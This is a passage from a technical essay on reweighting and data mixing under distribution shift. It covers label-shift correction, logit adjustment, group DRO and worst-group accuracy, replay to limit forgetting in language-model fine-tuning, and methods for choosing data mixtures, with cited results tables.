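The correction relies on accurate probabilities, and networks that fit all their training data are often overconfident. If the two hospitals differed only by label shift, the correction from the NIH to Mount Sinai would add log 43, or about 3.8, to the log-odds of pneumonia. That changes the predicted label for a patient with log-odds of −2 but not for one with −10. If long training has pushed every patient's log-odds further from zero, adding 3.8 is too small a correction. Menon and colleagues therefore recommend tuning κ or calibrating the network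 first.

*Prior2Posterior* (2024) addresses a related problem. A trained network's predictions can imply class frequencies that differ from those in its training data, so the method replaces π_y with the network's average predictions. This raised the accuracy of twelve existing models by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on two image datasets with many rare classes.

The other way is to put the adjustment into the training loss and then predict the highest score as usual. Compare the ordinary weighted loss,

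(1/π_y) log[1 + Σ_k e^(f_k − f_y)]

with the logit-adjusted one,

log[1 + Σ_k (π_k/π_y)^κ e^(f_k − f_y)]

where k runs over the wrong classes. The class frequencies move from outside the logarithm to inside. With κ = 1 and two classes at 99% and 1%, an example of the rare class needs a margin 4.6 larger than under the unadjusted loss to have the same loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both losses give the best classifier for the balanced target. Menon and colleagues note that adjusting the loss and adjusting the trained scores should give the same predictions if the objective is convex, but that neural networks may reach different solutions.

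Moving the factor c inside the logarithm doesn't make its effect permanent, because log(1 + ce^(−z)) is approximately ce^(−z) for a large margin z, so c acts as a weight again. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves that weights and added constants both stop mattering for linear classifiers on separable data. Multiplying the scores by a different constant for each class does have a lasting effect. If the loss for class y is log(1 + e^(−Δ_y z)), the classifier tends to one in which each class's margin is inversely proportional to its constant Δ_y. In the two-point example, Δ = 1 for the positive example and 4.6 for the negative one would put the boundary at −0.65 without any weights.

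Early in training, when all scores are close to zero, the gradients are the same as in weighted training with Δ_y as the weights, so the smaller constant for the rare class gives that class less influence on the updates. Kini and colleagues offset this by adding constants to the scores, and they call the loss that combines both adjustments the vector-scaling loss.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison on cats and dogs, with all training data fitted and each method's settings tuned, the results didn't follow the linear theory closely:

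| Method | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Unweighted cross-entropy | 60.5% |
| Multiplied scores | 60.2% |
| Added constants (logit adjustment) | 66.9% |
| Polynomial tail with cubed weights | 67.3% |
| Both score adjustments (vector scaling) | 69.3% |

Added constants did much better than multiplied scores, even though they should eventually stop working. This is probably because 1/log t shrinks so slowly that a network can fit all its data long before it gets near the limit. The results also depended heavily on tuning. The best κ was 3, well above the theoretical value of 1, and vector scaling reached only 58.6% when Wang and colleagues restricted the search to the settings Kini and colleagues had recommended.

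Using two corrections at once can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined logit adjustment with class-balanced sampling on a 100-class image dataset. Compared with logit adjustment alone, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 31.4% on the rarest classes but fell from 62.4% to 48.7% on the most common ones, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%. All these adjustments also assume label shift. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption is doubtful for rare classes, because a few training images may not represent the whole class.

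### Training for about one pass

The experiments by Byrd and Lipton and by Wang and colleagues were small by the standards of 2026, and the networks saw every image hundreds of times. Large language models usually make about one pass over most of their training text, and their training loss stays well above zero because no model can predict the next word with certainty.

The argument that the weights cancel doesn't apply when every example is new. The weighted gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the weighted risk, which has its own minimiser. Suppose a phrase is followed by a particular word 30% of the time in the source. If the occurrences followed by that word get four times the weight of the others, the best predicted probability for the word rises to 1.2/1.9, or about 63%, and more training moves the model closer to that value.

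Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models on non-separable data. They split the training set into the largest part that a linear model can separate and a remainder that it can't. In the parameter directions that the remainder determines, the weighted loss has a single finite minimiser that depends on the weights. Gradient descent approaches it at a rate of about (log t)²/t, much faster than the 1/log t rate for separable data.

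Weights presumably behave in one-pass training much as they do in the classical theory, although these theorems don't cover large language models. If so, they would also have the same drawbacks and limits. For example, weights based on a document's topic should matter mainly for models too small to learn every topic well.

A model that doesn't fit all its training data at first can come to fit it after many epochs of fine-tuning on a small dataset. A training loss close to zero on the heavily weighted examples is a useful warning, because those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient and doubling their weight will hardly change the model.

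## How much source performance is given up in practice?

Most published experiments report a drop in source performance that is small compared with the gain in target performance, but the drop grows as training favors the target more heavily. The best measurements come from classifiers trained to do well on their worst-performing group and from language models adapted to a new domain or language.

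### Training for the worst-off group

Suppose the training data consist of several groups, and we want a model that does well on whichever group it handles worst. The source is the training population with its usual mix of groups. The target is the group with the highest risk, so it can change during training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises that highest risk, which amounts to solving

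min over f of max over q of Σ_g q_g R_g(f)

where R_g(f) is the risk on group g and the weights q_g are nonnegative and add up to 1. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm for large networks that sets the weights as it trains:

1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η is a small step size.
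3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, with its loss multiplied by q_g.

If two groups have losses of 2 and 0.5 and η = 0.01, a hundred updates of each group would raise the first group's weight from 0.5 to 0.82. Its loss then tends to fall, which slows further increases in its weight. For convex losses, the error of the averaged parameters shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

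The final weights can differ from those that make all groups equally common. Suppose the two Gaussian classes from the label-shift example still have means of −1 and +1, but class 1 has a standard deviation of 2. With equal weights, the best single cut-off is 0.24, and the errors are 11% on class 0 and 35% on class 1. Minimising the worse of the two errors moves the cut-off to −0.33, where both are 25%. This cut-off corresponds to weights of 1/3 for class 0 and 2/3 for class 1, because class 1 is harder to classify. When the loss isn't convex, there may be no fixed weights that give the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example where that model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. This is the same problem as the dent in the frontier described earlier, and their convergence guarantee doesn't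 cover it either.

Group DRO was tested on three datasets. Waterbirds consists of photographed birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. CelebA is the hair-colour task with few blond men. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in its contradictions, which can mislead the model. The table gives average accuracy on the usual mix of groups, then worst-group accuracy, both in percent.

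| Dataset | No weighting | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Equal weights did almost as well on Waterbirds but lowered both accuracies on MultiNLI, apparently because training favored the rarest group over the others.

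The exchange looks less favourable if we count the people affected. Blond men make up about 0.9% of CelebA's training images. If they are the worst group for the unweighted model, a 41-point gain for them raises the average by about 0.35 points, so the other groups must have lowered it by about 2.4 points. The model makes roughly seven new mistakes on other people for each blond man it newly classifies correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on why the worst group's accuracy matters.

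These gains require strong regularisation or early stopping, since reweighting loses most of its effect in a network that fits all its training data. Under standard regularisation, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% both with and without group DRO. Under a much larger L2 penalty, it was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% without.

The Waterbirds results also suggest diminishing returns. Group DRO with a strong L2 penalty reached 96.6% accuracy on average and 84.6% on the worst group. Compared with the best unweighted model, its worst-group accuracy was 21 points higher and its average accuracy only 0.4 points lower. Sagawa and colleagues then added a term proportional to 1/√(group size) to each group's training loss, because small groups overfit more. This raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. They tuned the models differently, so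 the comparison is rough, but the pattern is consistent with a smooth frontier.

### Newer results for classifiers

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a popular alternative to group DRO, trains a network normally and then refits only its last layer on group-balanced data. According to *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), DFR's average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training by 0.7 points on MultiNLI, 3.8 on CelebA, 4.1 on a dataset of online comments and 9.7 on chest X-rays. On Waterbirds, DFR's average accuracy was higher, at 92.2% compared with 84.1% for ordinary training.

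The Waterbirds exception probably comes from how people compute the average. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) note in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* that species and background are almost independent in the Waterbirds evaluation images, so a plain average over those images describes a population much closer to the target than to the source. The 97.0% in the earlier table is the average for the training mix. Average accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same mix.

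Octadion and colleagues also provide more recent worst-group figures. They refitted only the last layer of each network, on features from a deliberately simple training setup. With a ResNet-50 network, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No weighting | 51.0% | 41.6% |
| Balanced subsample | 63.2% | 75.3% |
| Group DRO, last layer only | 65.4% | 75.7% |
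| DFR | 81.2% | 85.1% |

All these methods help, but the results are well below the best published ones, such as 92.9% for DFR on Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracy of unweighted training ranged from 20% to 84% across four pretrained networks and both datasets, even excluding failed runs. The choice of pretrained features can therefore matter as much as the choice of weights.

Their main experiment concerns models that return a set of possible labels, meant to include the correct one 90% of the time. In one case, a single confidence threshold produced sets that included the correct label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's coverage by up to 34.5 percentage points. Like adjusting a network's scores for label shift, this doesn't change the trained model, so it performs as well on the source as before.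 However, groups with looser thresholds get larger, less informative sets.

Reweighting may also help a rare group when it isn't known which examples belong to it. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a method that flags suspicious training images and gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one to two points. The method flagged about twice as many images as it should have, but giving extra weight to an image the model already classifies correctly does little harm. The result comes from a single training run on one dataset.

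In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. The algorithms improved accuracy on rare subgroups for only some types of shift, and better worst-group accuracy could come with worse results on other important metrics.

### When the target is unknown

Group DRO is a special case of a more general approach to unknown targets, which is to choose a set of distributions that the target might be and minimise the highest risk over the set. Instead of choosing α, one chooses how large the set should be and which shifts it should include.

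In the original Gaussian example, where both classes have a standard deviation of 1, allowing for a wider range of target frequencies can raise the source error. Class 1 makes up 10% of the source, and the lowest possible source error is 7.0%. If the target frequency of class 1 could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the best strategy is to train for 30%. The source error is then 9.8%, and the error is at most 13.9% for any frequency in the range. If the frequency could be as high as 50%, the best strategy is to train for 50%, which gives an error of 15.9% at every frequency. Allowing frequencies above 50% doesn't raise the source error further, because training for 50% already gives both classes the same error.

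Group DRO allows every possible mix of the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) defines a more flexible set with two limits. The first is on how far the group proportions can move from those in the training data, which is useful if we expect only moderate changes. The second is on how much the examples within each group can change. This second limit is proportional to 1/√(group size), so it allows more change in small groups, because 56 photographs, for example, can't represent all waterbirds on land.

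Jo and colleagues measure changes within a group by how far examples move in the network's internal representation. Many other distances between distributions only allow existing training examples to be reweighted, so they can't account for kinds of bird that the training set lacks. In tests where the minority group itself changed, Jo and colleagues report that existing robust methods failed and theirs did well. Their experiments put no limit on the group proportions, so they don't show how much source performance a tighter limit would preserve.

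Without group labels, one can allow any reweighting of individual examples that keeps the distribution close enough to the source. This is a less efficient form of insurance. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) includes these averages over five tabular datasets:

| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
| --- | --- | --- |
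| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| DRO, χ² distance | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| DRO, conditional value at risk | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| DRO, Kullback–Leibler distance | 69.0 | 43.2 |

The best of the three robust methods gained about three points on the worst group and lost about two on average, a much smaller gain relative to the loss than group DRO achieved. One of the three did worse than the ordinary network on both measures. Decision trees with no robust objective outperformed that network on both.

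An unsuitable uncertainty set can lower accuracy even on the shifted population. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested models that predict whether someone's income exceeds $50,000, after a shift in levels of education. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 55% and a worst-group accuracy of 8%. Generic DRO lowered these to 52% and 3%, while group DRO raised them to 70% and 56%. Both measures come from the shifted population, so the higher average doesn't show a gain on the source.

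### Replay in language models

For a language model, the source is usually general pretraining text, and the target is a new domain, language or task. If training continues on target text alone, the model gets worse at predicting general text, which researchers call forgetting. Replay reduces forgetting by mixing some pretraining data into the later training. If a share p of the examples comes from pretraining data, the expected training loss is

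p × source loss + (1−p) × target loss

This is the mixed objective with α = 1−p, so the data proportions set α directly.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied how much replay is necessary. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on domains such as scientific papers, emails and computer code. They used 300,000 to 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from each domain, and mixed in pretraining data as 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning mix. They stopped each run where the loss on held-out target text was lowest. A 1% share of pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting and hardly changed the target loss.

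They also fitted a formula for the rise in source loss,

A D^b / [(1 + Bp) N]^a + E

where D is the number of target tokens, N is the number of parameters, and A, B, E, a and b are constants for each domain. More target data means longer training and more forgetting, while a larger model forgets less. Replay has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the model's size by 1+Bp. For scientific papers B is 544, so 1% replay is equivalent to a model 6.4 times as large. For 30 million tokens of scientific papers, their constants imply these rises in source loss:

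| Model size | No replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 million parameters | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Replaying more data does not reduce the constant E, which is about 0.06 here. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and undoes some of the improvement made late in pretraining. B varies between domains, from a few hundred for text similar to the pretraining data to about 9,000 for mathematics exercises. Replay is therefore most useful when the shift is large.

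Longer training on a new domain requires more replay. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained a 12-billion-parameter model on about 12 billion further tokens of legal or German text, while replaying its pretraining data. The total number of tokens was the same for every replay share, so more replay meant less target text. Before this training, the target loss was 1.492 on legal text and 2.478 on German.

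| Target | Replay share | Target loss | Rise in source loss | Drop in general task accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| Legal | 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Legal | 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| German | 0% | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| German | 17% | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| German | 32% | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
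| German | 65% | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |

With 50% replay, the model kept 96% of the improvement on legal text and avoided 96% of the rise in source loss. The tradeoff was worse for German, where 65% replay kept 88% of the improvement and avoided 87% of the rise. In both cases, the first 10% or 17% of replay avoided most of the rise in source loss and barely reduced the improvement on the target. Thede and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between settings may be noise.

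The source loss shows less damage than the general tasks do. At 50% replay, the source loss had almost recovered, but the model still did 3.6 points worse on tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and other languages. The choice of measure can also change which method looks better. An alternative to replay is to average the parameters of the original model and the fully adapted one. With 60% of the weight on the adapted model, the legal loss was 1.013 and the source loss rose by 0.256, much more than with 50% replay, but task accuracy fell by only 3.0 points.

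Thede and colleagues also propose a method that adjusts the replay share during training. At each step, it scores candidate source and target examples by how much worse the current model predicts them than a reference model does, then trains on the highest-scoring half. The reference is the original model for source examples and a model trained only on the target for target examples. Replay starts near zero, because the model hasn't forgotten anything yet, and increases as forgetting appears. On legal text, replay averaged 21%. Target loss was the same as with 10% fixed replay, but source loss rose less (by 0.071) and task accuracy fell less (by 4.9 points).

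The method worked less well for Qwen models. Their pretraining data are not public, so Thede and colleagues had to replay another model's pretraining data. After the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on German, its source loss rose less than with 17% fixed replay (0.028 compared with 0.035), but its task accuracy fell more (6.1 points compared with 5.2). Optimising the loss on a substitute for the source data can therefore fail to protect task accuracy.

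Replay lowers target performance very little, even though new domains usually involve posterior drift. For example, the words that follow "The court" have different probabilities in contracts, news and sports reports. But a longer passage normally reveals its domain, so a large enough model can predict differently for each. A conflict between source and target performance is harder to avoid if fine-tuning should change how a model responds to the same prompt. In web text, for instance, another question may follow a question, whereas an assistant should answer it.

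### Choosing proportions from smaller runs

Testing many mixtures on a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers fit formulas to smaller runs to predict the best proportions. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) gives a formula that predicts the loss on any target domain from the mixture, the model size and the number of training tokens. A few small runs were enough to find good mixtures for much larger models. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of data from every domain and a mixture that stays fixed throughout training.

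A formula that predicts both losses also lets people choose α under a limit on how much the general loss may rise. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the common practice of choosing the domain share with the lowest predicted domain loss within such a limit. In the German experiment above, the general loss started at about 0.90. A 10% limit would rule out 17% replay, which raised the loss by about 14%, but allow 32% replay, which raised it by about 9%.

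Unlimited data is an unrealistic assumption for most targets. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, carried out more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small target dataset with abundant general text. The number of times the model sees each target example is

r = α × (total training tokens) / (target tokens)

With 50 million German tokens and 10 billion training tokens, α = 0.1 means 20 passes over the German text and α = 0.5 means 100. Too many passes lead to overfitting, but the target loss was lowest with as many as 15 to 20. That is far more than the four or so passes people usually recommend when all the data repeat, because here the general text keeps supplying new examples.

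The best α therefore depends on the length of training. With 50 million German tokens, it was 9.5% for a 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter one. These look very different, but Sedova and colleagues trained each model on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both come to roughly 20 passes. Their formula for the loss reflects the declining value of repetition by counting r passes as

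1 + r₁ (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))

passes over new data, where r₁ is a fitted constant. If r₁ were 10, for example, 20 passes would be worth 9.5.

Sedova and colleagues also compared a small, closely matched target dataset with larger, less selective ones. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with only the top 1% of documents as the target data, but 2.33 with a broader set from the top 10%. This is the usual trade-off between bias and variance, and the broader set did better because it needed less repetition during training. The researchers chose mixtures only for target performance, so the results don't show what happened to source performance.

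### MixMin

With many sources, we need to choose weights λ_k that add up to 1. For each choice, training returns a model f_λ, and we want the weights whose model has the lowest target risk. Checking any one choice requires a training run, but Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025) show in *MixMin* that under certain conditions one run per source is enough.

Let f_k be the best possible predictor for source k, which gives the true label probabilities if the loss is cross-entropy or the true average label if it is squared error. The best predictor for the mixture is

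f_λ(x) = Σ_k λ_k p_k(x) f_k(x) / Σ_k λ_k p_k(x)

where p_k(x) is the probability of input x in source k. If all sources have the same input distribution, the p_k(x) cancel and f_λ is just Σ_k λ_k f_k(x). We can then find the best weights by averaging the predictions of the separate models and minimising the average's loss on target examples. This problem is convex, because both losses are convex in the prediction and the prediction is linear in the weights.

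The reduction is exact if three conditions hold:

- The loss is cross-entropy or squared error.
- The model class contains the best possible predictor for every mixture.
- The sources all have the same input distribution.

The last condition means that the sources can differ from each other only by strict posterior drift. To see why this matters, suppose that a label has probability 0.2 in source A, 0.8 in source B and 0.65 in the target at some input. Averaging the two sources' predictions with a weight of 0.75 on B gives the target's 0.65. But if the input is three times as common in A as in B, retraining with the same weights gives 0.5. Language modelling avoids the problem if we treat a whole document as the label, with no input. Image classification generally doesn't avoid it, as Thudi and colleagues acknowledge.

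In practice, MixMin trains a small model on each source and starts with equal weights. It then repeatedly multiplies each weight by an exponential factor and rescales the weights, much as group DRO does. Unlike in group DRO, a source gains weight if its predictions lower the target loss.

Thudi and colleagues used MixMin to weight seven sources of pretraining text for four targets (three sets of exam-style questions and a collection of mathematical web pages). Training the small models that MixMin uses took about 0.15% of the computation needed to train the final 410-million-parameter model. The resulting mixtures lowered the target loss by 1% to 5% compared with standard mixtures. In a chemistry task with over a thousand sources, MixMin also did better than the natural proportions, and its advantage grew with the number of sources.

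The theory only partly explains this success. If the model class comes close to the best possible predictors, the chosen weights are provably close to optimal. But in the chemistry experiments, a model retrained on the mixture did much better than the weighted average of the small models, so the small models must have been far from the best predictors. Apparently, MixMin works as long as the small models indicate which sources are useful. Thudi and colleagues measured only target performance, so any loss of performance in other uses of the models is unknown.

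### The order of the data

The mixed objective depends only on the proportions of source and target data, and the classical theory assumes that training reaches the objective's minimiser. But fine-tuning a language model starts from parameters that already suit the source, and it usually ends long before the starting point stops mattering. That is probably why 1% of source data can preserve so much source performance in short fine-tuning runs, even though it would have very little effect on the minimiser if the source and target risks conflicted strongly.

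Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested the effect of data order directly. They trained 150-million-parameter models on up to 4 billion tokens, including only 4 million distinct target tokens. When they added general text to the final stage, they removed the same amount from the first, so the overall proportions stayed the same for a given number of passes over the target data.

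Moving general text to the end improved performance on the target itself. In the fine-tuning experiments, training without replay would have needed up to 1.87 times as much target data to match the best result with replay. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay makes the first steps of fine-tuning more stable and reduces overfitting to the small target sample. The reduction in overfitting is consistent with the theory for two labelled samples, where some weight on the source can lower the target risk by reducing variance.

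They then also allowed some target data in the first stage. Compared with keeping all the target data at the end without replay, the best schedules were equivalent to having this many times as much target data:

| Target | Replay only | Replay and earlier target data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer code | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mathematics | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Following instructions | 2.06 | 4.80 |

Replay was most useful when the model had seen no target data before the final stage. For code, it no longer helped once three-quarters of the target data had moved to the first stage.

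Most people can't change a model's pretraining, so Kotha and Liang also fine-tuned existing 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on a web-navigation task and 2% on questions in Basque, a language rare in web text. For those who can change pretraining, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that including domain data from early on worked better than adding it later at every replay share tested.
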